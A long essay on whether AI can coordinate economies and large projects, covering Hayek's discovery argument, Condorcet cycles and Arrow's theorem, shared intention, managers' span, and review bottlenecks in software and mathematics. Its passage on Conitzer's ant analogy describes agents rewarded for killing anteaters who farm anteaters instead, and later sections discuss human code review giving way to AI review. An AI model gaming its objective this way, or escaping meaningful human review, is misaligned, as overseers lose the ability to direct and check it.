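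Hayek conceded that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things, since that would mean knowing everything there was to discover. He relied on history instead, and believed that societies that used competition had discovered more. That is good evidence against twentieth-century planners, but they didn't have AI that could run ten thousand experiments at once. Hayek's argument therefore works best against a planner who tries to calculate everything in advance. If the planner experiments instead, the main worry is that a single authority decides which ideas are tried.

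### Planning an economy full of AI

AI may also make an economy harder to plan. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) grants, for the sake of argument, that today's computers could run a small economy of 1800. But firms and households now use AI too, so the planner would have to account for what their AIs decide. As AI improves, the economy becomes more sophisticated along with the planner. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that the planner would also have to model each of those AIs trying to predict all the others.

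Some of the blog's readers objected that a planner does not need to predict every decision, just as people can guess what a friend would like for lunch without simulating the friend's brain, and that it could also simply give orders. Another reader replied with an example in which copper and silver seem equally good to the planner for making some product, but each factory's AI knows that copper would leave a little useful scrap. All the factories ask for copper. The planner rations it, so they all ask for silver, and the planner now has to work out how they are reacting to its own rules. It could ignore their requests and assign the metals itself, but it would lose the scrap. The economy would still run, but less efficiently than if the factories had decided for themselves.

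The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts AI will ever predict complex systems accurately, because their parts influence one another. That would rule out a perfect plan, but a planner would only have to do better than markets, which are also imperfect.

Whether AI could plan a whole economy depends mostly on who has the computing power. If private firms' AI improves as fast as the planner's, the planner never catches up. If the planner owns most of the chips, or forbids firms to use advanced AI, the economy becomes easier to plan but probably also poorer, because firms lose those tools.

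### A planned economy and a much more centralised one

Most of these objections apply to an economy that a single authority plans in full, and much less to one that keeps prices and separate firms but leaves far more decisions to a few headquarters. Another of Cosmos Institute's readers compared a human body with an ant colony. Nobody plans either centrally, since individual cells and ants do most of the work, but the body is far more centralised. The reader thought AI could make the world more like the body, and took this to be Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. They do expect "significantly more centralization", but do not predict a single plan for everything.

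Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, describe how such a shift could happen suddenly. They separate AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with other workers. In their main example, output per worker is highest when a firm has

1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

members, where *c* measures how well those members coordinate. At *c* = 0.75, the value they give most of their human workers, the best size is six. At 0.97 it is about 57. Once *c* reaches 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and only customers' demand limits its size. More competent AI does not raise this number, and it may even make firms smaller, since one manager with AI agents can do more. But if AI crossed the threshold in coordination, an industry of many firms could quickly turn into one with a single giant. Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and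 present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. Even the giant would have to sell to customers who could refuse its price.

Acemoglu's deeper worry is about centralisation of this kind. In 2023 he warned that Google and Microsoft were already concentrating information in a few hands and that control of data keeps new competitors out. He also feared the political effects. He concludes that governments may now need regulation to keep the economy decentralised, although Hayek's followers have often used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation. The discovery argument gives some support to Acemoglu's conclusion. An economy with three retailers would still have prices, but someone with an unpopular product idea could offer it to only those three companies.

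An economy could also stay decentralised but need few human coordinators. Hayek wanted decisions made close to the knowledge they depend on, and AIs could make those decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rovers on Mars have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to reach them. Similarly, each shop and warehouse could have its own AI agent that watched local conditions and traded with the others at market prices, leaving human managers little to do. Customers would still have to decide what they wanted, since Hayek's economy serves "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

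## The case that large projects still need human judgement and a shared direction

Customers in Hayek's economy can choose without consulting each other because they can buy different things, but people who share a large project can't all get their own way. If a country can afford only one space programme, it has to pick one destination, and its citizens will disagree about which. People who think AI can't replace human coordinators often start from this disagreement. They also claim that people only carry out plans they accept, that somebody has to answer for failures, and that a shared direction consists of human commitments. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

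### Choosing the aim

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that once people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". He added that people who put their faith in the triumph of reason or in revolution must believe that all moral and political problems can be turned into technological ones. *Mindslaughter and the united front* (2020) quotes the passage.

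Apollo fits Berlin's distinction between ends and means well. Once Kennedy had chosen the Moon, the argument over whether to rendezvous in Earth orbit or lunar orbit was mostly about means, and a capable AI could probably have settled it sooner. But engineering could not show that the United States ought to go, and Eisenhower had not wanted to.

More intelligence would not necessarily produce agreement either. Suppose three ministers have to choose between a Moon base, a Mars probe and a space telescope. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben ranks them Mars probe, telescope, Moon base, and Chloe ranks them telescope, Moon base, Mars probe. If they vote on two projects at a time, Ana and Chloe choose the Moon base over the Mars probe, Ana and Ben choose the Mars probe over the telescope, and Ben and Chloe choose the telescope over the Moon base. Whichever project they settle on, two of the three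 ministers would rather have a different one.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. An AI that knew the ministers' minds perfectly would find the same cycle, because the preferences they stated are their real ones. It could hold the votes one after another, but then the order would decide the result. If the Moon base faces the Mars probe first and the winner faces the telescope, the telescope wins. If the Mars probe faces the telescope first and the winner faces the Moon base, the Moon base wins, so an AI that set the order would in effect be choosing the project.

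The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that people might reasonably want a method that works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order, and respects unanimous preferences. They might also want it to rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and never to let one person dictate the result. No method can do all of this when there are three or more options.

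Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so AI could help by finding out more than how each minister ranks the projects. Suppose it learned how much each minister would value each project, on a scale from 0 to 10 that meant the same for all three ministers.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Middle score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon base | 10 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Mars probe | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
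| Space telescope | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The cycle is gone, but the ministers now need a rule for using the scores. If they add up the scores, as a utilitarian would, or compare the middle scores, they choose the Moon base. A rule that protects whoever does worst, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, selects the telescope. An AI could apply all three rules instantly, but the scores don't show which rule is right, and Ben has good reason to object to one that leaves him with a 1.

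It is also doubtful that a score of 7 can mean the same for everyone. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers something doesn't solve the problem unless those strengths can be compared between people. Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less precision, and Arrow accepted late in life that they offered a way round his theorem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar impossibility arises if people have very different standards for awarding grades.

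AI could also mediate and help the ministers change their minds. Suppose a discussion convinced them that the main issue was cost, the telescope being the cheapest and the Moon base the most expensive. Chloe, who likes the cheapest option, might then rank the Mars probe above the Moon base. The Mars probe would beat both the others, and the cycle would disappear. Researchers have found that discussion sometimes aligns people's preferences in this way, and some AI tools aim to help groups reach such compromises.

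Real votes seldom produce a perfect cycle, but a clear majority doesn't end disagreement. Ana would still want her Moon base even if most people voted against it. The need to choose between people's aims is therefore a strong argument against leaving a public project entirely to a planner. The argument is weaker for a company with one owner, who can tell the AI what to aim for.

### Whether people will accept the plan

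A project may depend on people who argued against its aims and were overruled. A hospital's AI could draw up a rota that covered every shift at the lowest cost, but the plan would still fail if nurses who thought it unfair swapped shifts, called in sick or left.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment in which a policy raised cooperation more when participants had chosen it democratically than when the experimenters imposed it. The design let the researchers control for the possibility that groups that vote for a cooperative policy contain more cooperative people to begin with. A laboratory game is very different from a hospital or a Moon programme, but the result suggests that a vote can change behaviour as well as select a policy.

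That is evidence for giving people a choice, but they don't have to do the planning themselves. An AI could draft three rotas and let the nurses pick one. It could explain the result to each nurse who lost out, as George Low explained his decisions to Apollo's engineers, but it could talk to thousands of people at once. If its rotas kept working, the nurses might eventually stop asking for a vote.

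It can also be sensible to accept someone else's plan without a vote. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) argues that people have reason to let others plan for them when those others know more and can be trusted, or when working everything out themselves would take too much effort. An authority also saves a group from bargaining over every conflict. Shapiro was writing about human authorities, but an AI that planned better than any manager would give people the same reasons to follow it. Whether they could trust it would depend on whether it was aligned.

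A project carried out by AI agents and robots would need far fewer people's consent, because its leaders would not have to persuade a workforce the size of Apollo's 400,000 to take part. Congress would still have to approve the money, and taxpayers could still object to the spending. A railway built by robots would still affect the people living beside it. AI could therefore remove most of the need for consent from people working on a project, but much less of the need for consent from people outside it, unless the project's owners were powerful enough to ignore them.

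### Answering for failure

After the Apollo fire, James Webb had to answer for NASA. An AI could have done part of this job, and it might have explained the failure better than Webb did, since it could have read Sam Phillips's report. NASA or an insurer could have paid any compensation. But it is much less clear how an AI could suffer a penalty the public would accept. Webb lost much of his credibility in Congress, whereas switching off an AI mainly costs its owner the price of a replacement.

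This is a reason to keep somebody in charge, but it may not be a reason to keep many people. In the latest version of the management model described earlier, Farach considers a manager with a fixed duty to the whole project. If that duty takes ten hours of a forty-hour week and each worker needs five hours of attention, the manager can oversee six people instead of eight. If AI cuts the five hours to three minutes, the same manager can oversee 600. Responsibility limits the size of the team only if the manager has to spend time answering for each worker separately.

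However, a person who answers for 600 workers may not understand what they are doing. Webb hadn't seen the report on North American Aviation, but he would have understood it. An official who signed off millions of AI decisions that nobody had time to read could lose their job over a disaster they had no real chance to prevent. The public would have someone to blame but would be little safer. If responsibility is supposed to make people careful, a project needs enough people who understand its main decisions. How many it needs depends on how well AI can explain those decisions.

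Responsibility can also belong to a group. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert discusses the sentence "We did something horrible" when it means that people did it together, rather than that each did something horrible alone. If AI agents carried out most of a project, it would be hard to say who "we" referred to.

### What a shared direction consists of

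Gilbert's work on responsibility grew out of the wider question of what people have to do to act together. Strangers walking to the same station have the same destination, but nobody would say they share a project.

Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds an answer out of the plans that individuals make. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to buy a ticket and can't spend the same days in Paris, but she can decide later how to get from the airport to the house. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, on Bratman's account, if

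- each intends that they travel there together;
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car;
- each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and adjusts to what the other does;
- each will normally keep the intention if, and only if, the other does;
- all of this is out in the open between them.

The third condition is easy to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who both intend to paint a house, one all green and the other all purple. They don't yet share an intention to paint it. People can share an intention for different reasons, though. Two travellers may go to Boston together, one for the museums and the other for the seafood.

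Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, puts more weight on what people owe one another. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta can demand that he carry on, but a passer-by has no standing to do so. José also needs Marta's agreement to give up and go home. Gilbert explains this by saying that they have a joint commitment. People make one by openly showing that they are ready to be committed together, and normally none of them can cancel it alone. The commitment can exist even if neither of them wants to reach the bank and each plans to find a reason to stop, such as a quarrel or a sore knee.

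Many philosophers think it is too strong to say that nobody may quit a joint activity without the others' agreement. Bratman also doubts that acting together always creates obligations, since two people who raid a village together surely don't owe it to each other to do their part of the looting. Gilbert replies that they do, but that the obligation isn't a moral one.

On both accounts, a good plan doesn't become a shared direction until people take it up. An AI could propose the plan and remind people of it, but couldn't commit them to it. AI agents might be able to share an intention among themselves, since Bratman's conditions are mostly about keeping to plans and adjusting them, which software could conceivably do. It is harder to say whether an AI agent could have an obligation to anyone to do its part in a shared activity.

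These theories are hard to use in defence of human coordinators because they fit small groups best. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet. He leaves out an orchestra with a conductor, which Apollo resembled much more than it did a duet.

Shapiro argues that large projects usually include many people who don't share the aim. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. If Charlie then changes his mind and they finish, they have painted the house together, although neither was committed to getting it painted. Shapiro thinks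 a programmer at Microsoft may be in much the same position. Most Microsoft employees don't know one another, so they can't make their intentions depend on one another's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar, hypothetical example from the space race. A graduate student's rocket research exists only because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union, but the student thinks about a career and a mortgage and has no interest in the race. Gilbert's theory handles such cases better than Bratman's because it allows people to commit themselves to whatever one member of the group decides, even if they don't know one another. But Baker and Charlie have made no such commitment, since each has made a deal only with Abel.

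So not everyone on a large project has to share its aim. Somebody has to want the house painted and have the money or authority to direct the rest. But the others' lack of commitment becomes a problem when Charlie walks off. If Baker cared about the house, he would pick up a brush or tell Abel. He does neither, so Abel has to keep watch. A shared direction partly replaces supervision, and AI could make supervision very easy. An AI foreman would notice within minutes that Charlie had gone, and robot painters might never walk off. People may still value working together for its own sake, though the house would get painted without it.

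### The part of a manager's time that AI can't save

These arguments leave some work that managers may have to keep, but they don't show how much of it there is. In Farach's model, even a little of it limits a manager's span. Suppose a manager spends five hours of a forty-hour week on each of eight people. Of those five hours, four and a half go on routine matters such as schedules and reports, and half an hour goes on judgement. If AI cuts the routine part by 90 per cent, each person takes

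0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.95 hours

and the span rises to about 42. Cutting the routine part by 99 per cent would raise it to about 73. Even if the routine part disappeared, the span could never pass 40/0.5 = 80. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how the five hours really divide.

The limit applies to each manager, so a firm could still grow by hiring more managers. Farach also finds that judgement would come to determine what managers earn. If one manager needed half an hour a week for each person and another needed an hour, their teams would eventually approach 80 and 40 people. Under Farach's assumptions about pay, with workers receiving 65 per cent of what their team produces, the first manager would eventually earn about 57 per cent more. Better AI would not change that gap, because it would affect only how quickly the two managers reached their limits.

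The crucial assumption is that the half hour stays the same length. Farach points to a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tested AI models on decisions from software and research projects where the work could have gone in different directions. The models chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence had already appeared, and 21 per cent of the time when it emerged only after much more work. But training raised one model's accuracy on engineering decisions by 17.9 percentage points, and giving an agent advice from earlier attempts at the same tasks raised its success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent.

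Pan and colleagues don't report how well people would have chosen before they knew the results, so these figures can't show that managers have better judgement. If nobody could have known which direction was right, a human manager's half hour would add little, and the firm might as well let the AI guess. Farach says the remaining time could reflect uncertainty, judgement or accountability, and that the model can't separate them. AI could learn better judgement, but if the half hour exists because somebody has to answer for the decision, better AI would not necessarily shorten it.

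### Whether people could direct a superintelligent AI

A common compromise is for people to set the direction and AI to do everything else. Dorsey and Botha's plan for Block is close to this, since managers would choose what the company optimises. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gives a reason the compromise might fail if AI became superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than people in every respect. Even if such an AI obeyed people, they might be unable to give it sensible instructions, because it would have options that human concepts don't fit.

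Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines people who serve ants. In his first story, the people do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when colonies start to die. In another, the people have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters, so they set up anteater farms. The ants couldn't have ruled this out beforehand because they don't know what a farm is.

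Tighter rules avoid the farms but leave most of people's abilities unused. If people may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is but can't explain infection. If they may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal. In the last story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that people understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. The council is largely following its own theories about ants, and it isn't clear that the ants have any preference about space travel.

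This is a problem for the claim that people must choose the aims. The three ministers knew what a Moon base was. If an AI offered them a fourth project that no human could understand, their votes on it would mean very little. It is often suggested that AI could learn people's aims, but this is only a partial solution, because people may not yet have aims about things they can't imagine.

The analogy with ants has limits. People can state general aims, such as living longer, and leave the means to someone else, as patients do when they agree to an operation they couldn't perform. This works as long as someone can describe the results in terms the patient understands. Conitzer also accepts that AI might become cleverer than people without leaving them as far behind as ants are behind us. People could then follow its proposals with effort and help, and still have a useful say. He doubts AI will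 stop there, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But he thinks AI could realistically be vastly better than people at some things and worse at others, at least for a time. Until AI goes well beyond that stage, people can probably still set its direction.

After that, they could still refuse anything they didn't understand. The ants could have kept that much control too, but only by refusing the antifungal.

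## Why output may grow faster than organisations can coordinate it

People who hold the third view of AI and coordination expect output to outgrow organisations' review capacity, which is the amount of work an organisation can check, decide on and use in a given time. This could happen long before AI becomes superintelligent. Even people who refuse whatever they don't understand have to look at it first, and AI may give them far more than they have time to look at.

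### Speeding up one stage of the work

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the total time goes on one stage, and that stage becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a new software feature takes 100 days to get from idea to release, and programmers spend 30 of those days writing it. The other 70 go on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting approvals. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, it takes three days instead of 30. The total falls to 73 days, so the whole process is only 1.37 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, 70 days would remain, and the process could never be more than 1.43 times faster.

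This is the time for a single feature, but a firm can work on many at once. If AI let it write ten features in the time it used to take to write one, it could release ten times as many, as long as the later stages could handle them all without a growing queue.

Suppose a team of reviewers can handle ten items a day. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. If *λ* items arrive each day and the team can handle *μ*, the average item spends

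1/(*μ* − *λ*)

days between arriving and leaving.

| Items arriving per day | Average delay | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 16 | Keeps rising | Grows by 6 a day |

The delay climbs steeply as the team nears its limit of 10 items a day, because reviewers who run out of work on a quiet day can't save the spare hours for a busy one. Going from 8 items a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the delay four times as long. If AI doubles the flow from 8 to 16, the backlog reaches 120 items after twenty working days, and a new item then waits another twelve working days for its turn.

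Few organisations would let a backlog grow like that for long. They can hire more reviewers, review less carefully, turn work away or let some of it through unreviewed. So a shortage of review capacity may not produce a long queue, and it is worth checking whether the way work is reviewed has changed.

### Work that passes review but doesn't fit together

In the queue model, every item is separate, but items can also clash with one another. The formula Brooks used for pairs of workers gives 28 pairs for 8 items and 120 for 16, so doubling the output more than quadruples the number of possible clashes.

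Imagine that two teams in a bank each use AI to build a tool that lets customers change their address. Both tools work, and both pass review because a reviewer who looks at either one alone finds nothing wrong. But one sends the new address only to the card department and the other only to the mortgage department, so some customers' cards go to one house and their mortgage letters to another. This happens because nobody decided who should build the tool or what it should do.

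When a tool took three months to build, a team had good reason to ask whether another team already had one. If it takes an afternoon, asking around may take longer than building it, so teams may duplicate each other's work. An AI system that read every team's records, like the one Block plans, could spot the duplication early, but someone would still have to decide which team gives up its tool.

### What happened at a company that doubled its output

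Software is a good place to look for these problems, because programmers' tools record every change they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

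The company met the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained only a small part of the increase.

To estimate how much of the doubling was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

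Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, much like the jump from 8 to 16 in the queue example. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

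The queue got longer for a while. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that drew human comments were finished within about 63 hours. At the peak, finishing the same share took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took about 73. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more changes skipped careful human review.

This does not seem to have done much immediate harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or the human reviewers may never have caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, and these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

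Managers had the largest gain of any group. Their pull requests rose by about 86 per cent after they started using AI, probably because many had written little code before. That fits Dorsey's idea of player-coaches who still write code. But the study counted only pull requests, so it doesn't show whether these managers spent less time in meetings or helping their staff.

He and colleagues studied a company with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, and they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The decline in human review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting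 the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. Among people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent before such agents existed.

### From code to software that people use

More code is useful only if it ends up in software that somebody wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced how far the gains from AI reach, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread.

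They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding the second brought it to 180. The table gives the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work.

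| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain, since AI may write wordier programs. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, which increase by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

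A simplified version of their model, with a single stage, shows how poor. Let *A* be the amount of code that arrives and *H* the human effort available to deal with it. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 makes the finished output

1/∛(1/(2*A*³) + 1/(2*H*³))

When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent. Beyond that, extra code adds almost nothing. Doubling both the code and the human effort would double output.

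Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. They looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, sharply in some. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

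Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are bad or people need time to find the good ones. They also could not see most of the software that companies write for their own staff, so they may have missed useful new tools that never appeared in a public release or an app store.

Developers in both studies chose when to start using AI, so other changes in their work could account for some of the results. Neither study measured coordination directly. Releases might lag behind code because reviewers are overloaded, teams can't agree on what to release, or customers don't want more releases. A hobbyist programming alone, with nobody to coordinate with, could produce the same pattern. Both sets of data end by spring 2026, and AI has since become considerably better at writing and checking code.

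### Mathematicians and their referees

Mathematical output surged much more suddenly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November with the company's Claude models. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

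Finding people to read all this output is harder. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, recalls a specialist in an obscure field who guessed that at most about 30 people worldwide could follow her research. If AI produced a hundred papers in that field next month, the same people would have to referee them all while doing their own research.

The number of ordinary papers is growing too. Craven (2026) reports in *Where will all the papers go?* that the number of new mathematics papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals publish it, rose 56 per cent, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, thinks he could now use AI to produce two minor but useful papers a day and still read them carefully enough to catch all but subtle errors.

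Craven argues that more authors won't mean more referees. Editors choose referees whom they know or who have published in the field, and they will probably avoid people who seem to produce papers with AI, so requests will go to the same experts as before. Peer review also depends on mathematicians refereeing other people's papers because they want their own refereed. If everyone owed one report for each paper they submitted, somebody who submitted two papers a day would owe two reports a day. An AI company that submitted hundreds might supply no referees.

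arXiv's managers decided to turn some work away. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that it received 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. They led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap. Jones (2026), in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reports that October's total still reached a record 42,152. A limit on each author can't stop the total from rising if enough new authors join, though without the limit it might have risen further.

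Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. The limit will make good papers wait, but lifting it wouldn't give the moderators more time, so arXiv would have to automate more of their work or check less.

Other mathematicians want to change what they publish and reward. Goldman (2026) argues in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* that journals are no longer needed. Craven agrees that arXiv is now the main way of distributing results, but notes that a journal still gets somebody to read a paper and gives its author a credential that employers trust. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks those bodies to announce now which kinds of work they will reward. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a new website where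 mathematicians can publicly examine and correct AI-generated results. These ideas might direct experts' attention better, but they don't increase the number of experts.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks this is a poor objection, and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson has a point, because an unrequested proof can still be very good, but nobody had agreed on who would read the 722 manuscripts or which to read first.

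Aaronson expects the new ideas to be useful if and when mathematicians understand them, unless people let AI do the understanding and applying as well. One AI system could then use another's theorem without waiting for anyone to read it, in which case the shortage of readers would hold back human understanding of mathematics much more than mathematics itself.

### Using AI to review AI's work

How long people remain the bottleneck depends on whether organisations can work around them. Demirer, quoted by MIT Sloan, advises firms to "look at where people are spending too much of their time". If people are spending it reviewing work, the obvious remedy is to have AI review the work too.

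Many programmers already use AI to help review code. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1 per cent of developers had no experience of AI in code review, and about 79 per cent used it to help understand a change or guide their review. Only 13 to 23 per cent, depending on the task, let it write review comments by itself. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had more changes to review, though the survey can't prove that.

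AI review may also be improving mathematics. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. A search for counterexamples found major errors in 5.95 per cent of 656 papers posted before August 2026, but in only 1.46 per cent of 137 papers from August and September. The drop is encouraging, but the later figure represents just two papers, and a search for counterexamples can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem.

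The main risk is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI author, a risk that Patel's copied managers would also run. Suppose the author checks its own work and catches nine faults in ten, and the reviewer is equally good. If the two miss faults independently, only one in a hundred gets through. If the reviewer is a copy of the author and misses exactly the same faults, one in ten still gets through, because the second check catches nothing new. A firm can reduce this risk by using different models and by asking a person to check a random sample.

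Reviewing also teaches people how a system works, and they would lose that knowledge if AI did all the reviewing. A compromise is to let AI approve the simple changes and send the rest to people. In the queue example, if AI could safely approve 8 of the 16 items that arrive each day, the delay would fall back to half a day. This is safe only if the AI sorts the changes well, because no person will review a dangerous change that it classes as simple.

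### Output that a computer can check

Some work can be written in a form that a computer can check with near certainty. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and software can then verify every step. Teams of AI agents have already produced very long proofs of this kind. Once a proof passes, no referee has to go through it line by line, which could spare experts much of the work of checking.

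The software verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. If a problem about all prime numbers were mistakenly written in Lean to cover only the even ones, a valid proof would need to deal only with the number 2. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement is usually much quicker than checking a proof, so formal verification still helps a good deal even if people have to check the statements.

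Automatic checking works less well outside mathematics. Programmers can write automatic tests, but each of the bank's two address tools would have passed its own. To catch the clash, someone would have had to know that both tools existed and test them together. Checking whether a nurses' rota is fair is harder still, because the nurses would first have to agree on what "fair" means. An organisation that relied only on what computers can check would tend to neglect anything it couldn't specify, including whether the work was worth doing.

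### Splitting work into smaller projects

Firms could also try to divide their work so that people have little to coordinate. AI helps by letting one person do work that used to take a team. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gain may have been larger in newer repositories because their code has fewer old connections to work around, but they also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

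Small projects leave some coordination to other people. If a thousand programmers each release a separate budgeting app, they don't have to agree on anything, but their customers have to choose between a thousand apps. App stores may already show this effect, with more apps on offer but no more total use. Programmers will also solve the same problems many times over, though this matters less when AI makes each solution easy to produce.

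Some projects can't be split into independent parts. Apollo's lander had to dock with its command module, and a railway needs the same gauge along the whole line. Agreed standards let separate teams build such parts, but someone has to set the standard and change it when it turns out to be wrong. A society that avoided every project needing such agreement could still produce plenty of apps, but it could not land people on the Moon.

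### Taking people out of decisions

Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, goes further in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an extract from his book. He argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep people involved in decisions "a machine could have made yesterday", by which he means only decisions that no longer need a person.

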